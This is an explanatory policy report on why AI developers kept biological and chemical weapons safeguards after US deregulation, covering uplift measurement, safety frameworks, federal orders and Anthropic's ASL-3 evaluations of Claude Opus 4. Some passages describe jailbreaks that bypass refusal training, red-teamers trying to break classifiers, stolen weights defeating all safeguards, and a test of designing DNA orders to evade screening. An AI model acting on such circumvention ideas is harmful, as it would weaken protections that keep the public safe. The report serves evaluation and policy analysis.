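# Why AI developers kept biological and chemical weapons safeguards after the United States deregulated AI in 2025

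## What are CBRN safeguards, and why is their survival taken as a test of developers' motives?

CBRN safeguards are measures AI developers use to try to stop their models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They are trained on a great deal of published science and can answer technical questions at length, which helps chemistry students but might also help terrorists. Most of the effort goes into chemical and biological weapons. One reason, which OpenAI gave in its first safety policy, is that the materials are easier to get. Good instructions would be of little help to someone who wanted to build a nuclear weapon but had no enriched uranium.

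In 2025 the US government withdrew most of its formal pressure on AI developers over safety. The leading developers kept their biological and chemical weapons safeguards anyway, or tightened them. People have long argued about whether AI companies mean what they say about danger. How much this evidence helps settle the argument depends on what the safeguards are and what the companies had promised beforehand.

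### Uplift, thresholds and the if-then form

The main worry is that a model might stand in for an expert adviser on weapons production, greatly increasing the number of people able to make and use such weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the thinking behind many company policies, described this risk in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

This is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve towards a weapon with a model than with other available tools. A model that repeats a library textbook provides no uplift, however alarming the text looks. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) measured uplift against search engines and textbooks, and a footnote excluded other companies' language models from that baseline. Without the exclusion, each developer could call its own model harmless by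 pointing to a rival's dangerous one.

Uplift is easy to define but very hard to measure. In Karnofsky's ideal experiment, determined and reasonably talented people with no relevant background would try to produce and release a particular weapon. Only some would have access to the model, and researchers would count the successes in each group. Nobody can run this experiment because it could release a real weapon. Researchers can set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert advise novices over Slack in place of a future model, which shows where the novices get stuck and where advice helps most. The most common test in 2024, which was much cheaper, was to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry and grade its answers.

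A model that does badly on such quizzes would probably make a poor weapons adviser, but one that does well might not make a good one. This had become a practical problem by 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was high either.

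A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger protections. A safety framework is the published policy that lists the thresholds and the protections attached to each. Its basic form is conditional. Karnofsky's example is roughly that if a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, then the developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

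Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models next year can sign the same promise as people who never expect them, who anticipate having to do little beyond the testing. Karnofsky also recommended a buffer, so that the protections start when tests suggest that the threshold is near. Developers have since used a similar idea called precautionary activation, in which they apply the stronger protections when they have not found that a model has crossed the threshold but cannot rule it out.

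### The layers of protection

Developers combine several protections because none is fully reliable. The oldest is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Users can often bypass it with a jailbreak, a pattern of dialogue that leads the model to break its rules. In 2024, Karnofsky described reliable refusal as an open problem.

The next layers are needed because refusal will sometimes fail. Classifiers are separate models that read prompts or answers and block or flag the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which are still on its policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), the classifier scores an answer while the main model is still producing it. Account monitoring is a slower, more thorough check on how people use the service that lets the company spot a new jailbreak or act against a user. Under vetted access, the developer loosens the filters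 for particular customers, such as safety testers, after checking their trustworthiness and purpose.

Weight security protects the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training and run the model without classifiers or monitoring. Every other layer would therefore fail if someone stole the weights or the developer published them.

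### What developers had promised by the end of 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises in July 2023, when they agreed to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to give significant attention to the ways a model could lower the barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and to protect unreleased model weights. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and they didn't set a level of danger at which the companies would have to act.

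The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined that September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action. Executive Order 14110 followed in October.

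Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic modelled its numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 because the weapons-related information the model could supply was either also available through a search engine or too unreliable to add much risk. Level 3, or ASL-3, would apply once access to a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, and it called for much stronger defences against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind its models.

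Anthropic noted that its level 2 measures for released models overlapped substantially with what it had promised the White House in July. The expensive level 3 measures went well beyond those promises. This is evidence that the company was acting on its own beliefs, but only modest evidence, because Anthropic also wrote that it had designed the policy in the spirit of emerging government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. In the announcement, Anthropic compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a sale, and said it hoped to start a "race to the top" among competitors.

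OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023. The OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) document graded models on four levels of CBRN risk.

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Provide information about as useful as a textbook or search engine |
| Medium | Give existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat |
| High | Enable someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a threat; or enable an expert to develop a new kind |
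| Critical | Enable anyone to create a known threat; or enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one; or, connected to equipment, complete the whole production cycle without a human |

OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or below with its safeguards in place. A model with high underlying ability could therefore still be released if the safeguards lowered its risk to that level. OpenAI presented the framework as one way of meeting its July 2023 commitments and restated the release rule in an update for the February 2025 Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025).

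The promises became international in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. Some supporters saw the agreement as a step towards law. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), xAI's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks said the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

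At the end of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had fairly detailed frameworks, and the other Seoul signatories were due to produce theirs within weeks. Some of the three frameworks were firmer than others. Google DeepMind had defined its thresholds but would choose the matching protections case by case, as Karnofsky noted in the Carnegie Endowment paper.

The strongest safeguards were also still mostly plans. Karnofsky judged in September 2024 that even the best models probably could not yet help many more people to deploy catastrophic weapons. Anthropic's October 2024 description of its ASL-3 protections was explicitly non-binding, and the company did not activate them until May 2025. It is therefore a little misleading to say that developers "kept" their safeguards after deregulation, because in large part they had only promised safeguards that they did not yet have to put in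 place.

### Conviction or regulatory strategy

According to the conviction explanation, developers keep the safeguards because their leaders and staff believe the danger is real. The evidence is largely what those people have said over a long period. Fortune (2026), reporting on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, noted that he had been warning about AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons for years. Amodei himself writes that Anthropic already saw in 2023 and 2024 that AI might become capable of producing biological weapons. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) quotes Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, who wrote in 2025 that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Such statements could also be strategic, but a pretence would take some effort to keep up for years, through a change of government that made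 the message unwelcome.

The regulatory-strategy explanation holds that developers keep the safeguards to avoid, shape or prepare for regulation. Its best-known proponent is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending public rules to private advantage. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected the charge, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind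 Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Kayser-Bril (2026) gives a quite different version in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making in Europe, argues that executives talk about future catastrophe to draw politicians' attention away from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. As evidence, he notes that executives including Musk called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. He also notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, adopted the language of existential risk that September, praised the industry's voluntary rules, and later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial, and Kayser-Bril is guessing about what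 the executives intended.

Sacks and Kayser-Bril agree that the fear is a tactic, but Sacks thinks it is meant to bring about more regulation, of a kind that burdens smaller competitors, while Kayser-Bril thinks it is meant to bring about less. Both mainly attack what companies say. Companies give up little by talking, whereas they lose legitimate uses of their products when a classifier turns away honest biologists, as it sometimes does. To explain the safeguards, a believer in either theory would have to make the further assumption, which is possible, that companies keep them to make the talk credible.

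A milder version of the argument requires no bad faith. Anthropic has openly said that it hoped policies like its own would become industry standards or inform legislation. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* the thinking that voluntary practice would serve as a floor for regulation if political will was strong, and might be the best anyone could get if it was weak. An early advocate of such policies argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary adoption could not replace regulation. Someone who sincerely fears engineered pandemics has good reason to want a law that binds competitors too, so a developer's pursuit of regulation is not by itself evidence that its concern is insincere.

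### Why the fall in federal pressure looks like a test

Before 2025 the two explanations predicted much the same behaviour. A company that believed in the safeguards and one that feared Washington would both have signed the White House commitments, published a framework and tested for weapons knowledge. Once the pressure from Washington eased, the safeguards should have weakened if fear of Washington drove them, but stayed if conviction did. The change works like a natural experiment because it reduces one suspected cause and shows whether the effect persists.

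The inference depends on several doubtful premises. It assumes that pressure fell for biological weapons in particular, not just for AI safety in general, and that developers expected it to stay low. But administrations change, and protections like ASL-3 take a long time to build, so even a company with no convictions might keep them ready for the next president. The inference also assumes that the federal government's demands were the ones that mattered, when state legislatures, the European Union, courts and customers could all have had their own. Finally, it assumes that the safeguards cost enough for a company to be tempted to drop them. Anthropic says that it put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost, which would make the survival of those protections weaker evidence of its motives.

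Deregulation is hard to treat as a natural experiment, mainly because other causes did not stay constant. Models improved quickly in 2025, and if-then frameworks call for stronger protections as models improve, so the safeguards should have become stricter that year even if politics had not changed. A developer could therefore have tightened its safeguards and still done less than it would have under closer government oversight, and nobody can observe what it would have done.

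Loosening the safeguards would not have proved developers insincere either. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons. According to Williams and Freund, it also argued that a developer which slowed down alone would let less responsible ones take the lead. Both a sincere believer and an opportunist could reason that way. The test also cannot be applied to Sacks's version of the regulatory-strategy explanation, because if Anthropic's warnings were aimed at state legislatures, federal deregulation would give the company no reason to drop its safeguards.

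## How far did federal pressure on biological risk ease?

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, ending the main federal rule that made developers tell the government about dangerous models. The revocation had a limited effect on biological weapons safeguards because no federal rule had ever required developers to install a classifier, refuse questions about pathogens or hold back a model that could help terrorists.

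The argument about motives depends on whether pressure fell over biological weapons in particular, and the record on that is mixed.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot by itself command a private company. When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, he therefore gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from AI companies. The department was to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

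The duty to report applied to companies working on "dual-use foundation models". These were large, general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security or public health. The order's first example was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons, which is close to what developers call uplift. The duty applied even if the developer had added safeguards such as a classifier.

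Nobody could easily tell which models met this definition, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set better criteria. The duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

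Biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, but size is a poor guide to their danger. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Center for Health Security, Hopkins argues that their training data may give them more worrying biological abilities than large language models have. A language model could perhaps supply the steps for making a known pathogen, for which drugs or vaccines already exist, while a biological model might design a new pathogen that evades them.

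A company above a threshold had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and its red-teaming results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write testing guidance. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. They also had to describe what they had done about the risks.

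The order was light regulation. Companies had to hand over any results from biological weapons tests, but they did not have to run the tests, and they could release a model even if its results were alarming. The order probably put pressure on developers mainly because they could foresee stricter rules, which officials would be tempted to write after reading that a model could coach a novice through making a weapon. The Trump administration also saw this prospect, and complained in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

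The pressure was also brief. After the 90 days of preparation, the reporting duty could have run for slightly less than a year before Trump ended it.

### What ended in January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which cancelled 78 earlier orders and memoranda. In its statement of purpose, he gave diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy as his reasons and didn't mention AI or weapons. The revocation therefore doesn't look like a considered judgement that developers could stop worrying about bioterrorism.

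The revocation ended the reporting duty, including the special threshold for biological models. Evo 2, which Hopkins describes as the largest biological model, came out a month later, in February 2025. It has 40 billion parameters, and its training took 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twenty times the old threshold. The duty had applied to companies, so it might not have covered the nonprofit institute that developed Evo 2 anyway. A scholar at Hopkins's centre provided a safety evaluation of the model, though no federal rule required one.

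Much of the other federal pressure survived. The Defense Production Act remained law, so a later president could order the same reports again. The companies' July 2023 commitments to the White House still stood because no regulation had replaced them. NIST had separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by Congress's research staff, notes that those agreements left out some leading developers and did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

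In early 2025, nobody outside the administration could be sure that this testing would continue. Trump had ordered his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as they saw fit. He had also ordered a review of the Biden administration's national security memoranda, one of which provided for government evaluation of leading AI models.

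On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for American dominance in AI and an action plan to achieve it. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that onerous regulation would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. Developers knew that the administration opposed heavy regulation, but until the plan appeared in July they had little idea what it would want from them on biological weapons.

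### DNA synthesis and the renamed testing body

The first sign came from outside AI policy, in Executive Order 14292, which Trump signed in May 2025. The order mostly concerned research that makes pathogens more dangerous, but it also covered companies that make DNA to order. A scientist can send such a company a genetic sequence and receive the physical DNA by post, and a terrorist could try to do the same. To guard against this, companies can screen orders by checking the sequence against known dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. Screening matters for AI because it could stop someone even after a chatbot has given them good advice.

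Biden's AI order had encouraged screening by requiring federally funded institutions to buy their DNA from companies that screened. The January revocation removed that requirement. According to Hopkins, the May order renewed it and included a means of enforcement. The administration had therefore restored one of the Biden order's biosecurity measures within months of revoking it, without regulating AI developers.

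The administration's policy on DNA was stricter than its practice, because it missed the 1 August 2025 deadline for a revised screening framework that would turn the policy into working rules. The earlier framework had not fully dealt with split orders, in which a buyer gets harmless-looking fragments from several companies and joins them together. No company can see what its competitors are shipping, so Hopkins wanted a third party to hold a shared database of suspicious orders, which would probably need money from Congress.

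In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, the body inside NIST that tested AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Dropping "safety" fitted the new mood in Washington, but the work changed less. CAISI was to manage voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. The Action Plan soon gave it specific biosecurity tasks.

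### The Action Plan of July 2025

The administration published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In its deregulatory opening chapter, the White House proposed to ask businesses which federal rules held AI back, and to have agencies revise or repeal those that did so unnecessarily. Agencies would consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give it AI-related money. They would also review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and orders for anything that unduly burdened AI. NIST would delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, but the list of deletions did not include weapons.

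In the last few pages, however, the administration warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national security risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It wanted CAISI to evaluate leading models with their developers and with agencies that had expertise in these weapons, and federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for the work.

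A separate section on biosecurity included the DNA policy from May. Institutions with federal research funding would have to use DNA suppliers with robust screening, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on the institutions' word. DNA companies would get a way to share data about suspicious customers. CAISI and the national security agencies would build and update evaluations of biological risk from AI models.

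People who worried about AI and biological weapons were mostly pleased with the plan. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, put the section on evaluating national security risks at the top of his list, though he cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Hopkins noted that several of the biosecurity provisions matched her centre's recommendations. Her main worry about the testing was that CAISI might take on too much. Leading companies already ran many expensive biological evaluations, and she thought the government should concentrate on abilities that could lead to a pandemic.

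None of this put much pressure on developers. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the plan as applying primarily to the government. The DNA rules were for research institutions, and CAISI's evaluations were voluntary for companies. But the plan did put the administration on record as believing that the danger was real.

Federal policy on openly published model weights, however, worked against biological safeguards. The administration wanted more American models of this kind and left the decision to publish entirely to the developer. It attached no condition about biological abilities, although publishing a dangerous model's weights would defeat the model's other safeguards.

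Technical cooperation continued. CAISI staff tried to break Anthropic's classifiers in 2025. Anthropic also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile, to build a classifier for dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Biden had ordered the department to develop tools and guardrails against weapons risks from AI, and this kind of work continued after his order ended. The cooperation is evidence of shared concern more than of pressure, because a company would be glad to help whether it feared these weapons or wanted good relations with the government.

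### The two main examples came before the plan

The Action Plan is too late a starting date for the relevant deregulation. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, on 22 May 2025, two months before the plan. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having High capability in biology, on 17 July, six days before the plan. Neither company could have been responding to the published plan, although both may have had some idea of what was coming.

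Only the January change could have affected the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, released four months later, and ChatGPT agent, released almost six months later. Even that change may have come too late to influence their basic design, because Anthropic had described its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, before the presidential election.

The two releases show that developers went ahead with protections after the federal reporting duty had ended, while the administration's intentions on biological weapons were unclear. This is decent evidence that the safeguards did not depend on the reporting duty. It is much weaker evidence of how developers would behave if they were sure the federal government did not care about biological risk, because they were never sure of that. For the first half of 2025 they were waiting for the administration's plan, and when it was published it named biological weapons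 as a national security risk.

### Federal involvement returned in 2026, mainly over hacking

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under it, the National Security Agency would lead development of a classified test of how well AI models could carry out cyber operations. A model that scored highly enough would become a "covered frontier model". Its developer could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

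The law firm Ropes & Gray called this the administration's first direct engagement with testing leading models before release. That seems slightly overstated, given CAISI's existing role, but the NSA was certainly a more powerful partner. The firm also noted that developers might not know in advance whether a model would qualify, because the criteria were secret. The order ruled out mandatory licences or approvals for new models, but Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most of an industry has joined.

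Biden's definition of a qualifying model covered CBRN weapons, hacking and loss of human control, whereas Trump's covered only hacking. A model that was excellent at helping people make pathogens but poor at hacking would therefore not be a covered frontier model. The leading general-purpose models tend to be good at both, so the government would probably see them anyway, but the benchmark in the order would not measure their biological capabilities. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety towards AI security, meaning the protection of AI and other systems from threats such as cyberattack.

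According to the same briefing, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which was more coercive than anything in Biden's order. This shows that an administration opposed to regulation could still act against a particular model when it was worried enough, and a prudent developer might expect similar treatment for a model that gave real help with a biological weapon. However, the suspension came about a year after Anthropic and OpenAI had put their main biological safeguards in place, so it can only help explain why they kept them after that intervention.

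On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary testing framework that the June order called for. The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the government had added biology to the tests.

### The September accord and the Senate talks

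The federal government explicitly addressed biological weapons again on 29 September 2026, when Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of all kinds. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models for risks that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole process.

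The accord returns to the voluntary approach of the July 2023 promises, which also covered biological risk. Its outside audit of a company's controls goes further than the outside red-teaming in those promises. But Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, which signed in 2023, are not part of the accord.

The accord created no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though under its text it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes the accord's contents as voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation the official response to an alarming run of AI safety failures, several of which involved models breaking into outside systems.

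The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A year earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. His praise for an agreement that listed biosecurity among the risks suggests that he had objected less to the safeguards than to government rules requiring them.

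Senators were meanwhile discussing such rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) set out what was known of a draft by two Republicans, majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz wrote that they were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Their bill would have given developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could have blocked the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged the decision in court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws.

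This would have been far stronger than Biden's order, which required a company to report a bad test result but let it release the model anyway. Under the draft, the result might have stopped the release. The senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They had not yet settled how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests.

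Thune said that guardrails for the most advanced models made sense to him, but Trump disagreed (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress.

By 29 September, the day of the accord, the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill. Any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. The Commerce Committee's senior Democrat published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported, but this rival proposal brought a law no closer.

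### How long the pressure was off

| Date | Federal action or product release | Consequence for biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Developers must report relevant test results |
| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 | The reporting duty ends |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | None directly; it starts work on the Action Plan |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | DNA screening returns as a condition of research funding |
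| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 | First use of ASL-3 protections |
| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Testing stays voluntary |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent | First use of High capability safeguards in biology |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | CAISI to test models for weapons risks, with developers' consent |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | None directly |
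| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary review, triggered by hacking ability |
| 3 August 2026 | Official confirms that the testing framework is complete | Unknown |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Six companies promise to monitor biological and chemical risks |

The clearest loss was the duty to report, which ended in January 2025. No binding federal duty had replaced it by October 2026. The expectation of stricter rules probably mattered more to developers, but changes in it are harder to date. It must have dropped sharply in January 2025 and stayed low until at least June 2026, when the administration began to take an interest in models before their release. The Senate talks probably raised it again that September, before they stalled.

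The federal government remained concerned about biological weapons throughout this period. Its longest silence on the subject, from January to May 2025, looks more like a by-product of a hurried mass revocation than a change of mind. The administration did not encourage developers to drop their biological safeguards in any of these orders and plans. A company that dropped them after July 2025 would have been ignoring a danger the government had just described in print, and could have expected little leniency from the government if someone had then used its model in an attack.

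This makes the episode a weaker test of whether developers believed in their safeguards than the word "deregulation" suggests. Fear of new federal rules explains much less of their behaviour after January 2025 than before, but fear of how the government would respond to a biological attack still explains about as much.

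## What did Anthropic switch on with Claude Opus 4, and on what evidence?

In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, mainly classifiers to stop the model from helping with biological weapons and tighter security to stop anyone from stealing its weights. Anthropic did this because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not concluded that the model was.

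### Why Anthropic acted without a finding

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the relevant capability threshold, which Anthropic calls CBRN-3, as the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to get, make or use CBRN weapons. Someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering would count as having such a background. Anthropic compares what that person could do with the model's help to what they could have done with the tools of 2023.

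Anthropic's announcement said its policy required the stronger protections if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. On that reading, Anthropic's own rules made ASL-3 compulsory once the tests left real doubt. But elsewhere in the announcement, the company described the activation as a choice that the policy allowed. The difference matters a little for judging Anthropic's motives, because going beyond one's own rules is better evidence of conviction than following them. Still, Anthropic had written the rules itself, and no regulator would have punished it for reading them more loosely.

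The tests also had limited influence on the decision. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had stayed below the threshold but had done better than its predecessors on some weapons-related tasks. After that launch, Anthropic decided to put the new protections on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were needed and expected to have to fix problems with them once they were in use. The tests on Claude Opus 4 gave the company no reason to change its mind.

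Anthropic did use the results to decide which protections to apply to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model launched alongside Opus 4. Sonnet 4 improved on Sonnet 3.7 by a smaller margin, so Anthropic released it under the older ASL-2 protections. The company also reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

### The planning trial

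The test closest to the threshold's wording measured how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card, which reports its tests of the two models, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, so that refusals would not obscure the model's knowledge. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

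The average score was 25% in the control group, 42% in the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% in the group with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic measured uplift by dividing a group's score by the control group's, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was therefore below the lower threshold of 2.8. Anthropic could have used this result to justify skipping the expensive protections, but it judged 2.53 too close to 2.8 to be reassuring. This was sensible because the groups were small. Anthropic reported a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points on both the control score and the Opus 4 score. If those margins describe the uncertainty in the averages, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.

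The lines are hard to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had not explained where they came from, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. Five times the control group's 25% would be 125%, which no plan could score if the rubric stopped at 100%. Anthropic did not publish the rubric or its maximum score. It may have withheld the rubric to avoid helping terrorists, but Ho and Berg doubted that this explained every omission, since the range of possible scores is hardly dangerous information.

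The trial is decent evidence that Claude Opus 4 helped non-experts write better plans, but much weaker evidence that they could have carried them out. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, though people using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer than the control group. Anthropic also acknowledged that a written plan leaves out materials, persistence and the tacit knowledge that people usually pick up by working in a laboratory.

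*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small study Anthropic ran on this last point. In 2024 the company asked eight people to follow basic biology protocols in a real laboratory, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no uplift from Claude. But everyone did surprisingly well, with or without Claude, which suggested to Anthropic that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many sceptics believe. The study was too small and its tasks too simple to settle much either way, and in September 2025 the company was helping to pay for a larger laboratory study.

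Despite its faults, the planning trial was more than most competitors had. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six developers it covers. It is part of a comparison by the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Meta, since Ho and Berg mention an earlier trial with Meta's Llama 3 model.

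### Expert red-teaming and automated tests

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days questioning the models about weapons development. They reported that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain points on the way to a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. In this kind of red-teaming, experts can find where a model is useful and where it fails, and can notice errors that a novice would follow. But the result is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Anthropic set no pass mark for it.

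The automated tests were cheaper to repeat and easier to compare across models. They gave a mixed picture.

| Test | Claude Opus 4's result | Anthropic's line |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks with several steps | 0.83 and 0.72 | Below 0.5 rules the threshold out; above 0.8 suggests the model has reached it |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Above the expert average | The expert average, 22.1% |
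| Questions on biological weapons | Beat experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Designing DNA orders to evade screening | No complete success | One complete success |
| General laboratory biology, four tasks | Human level or better on three | Human level on all four |

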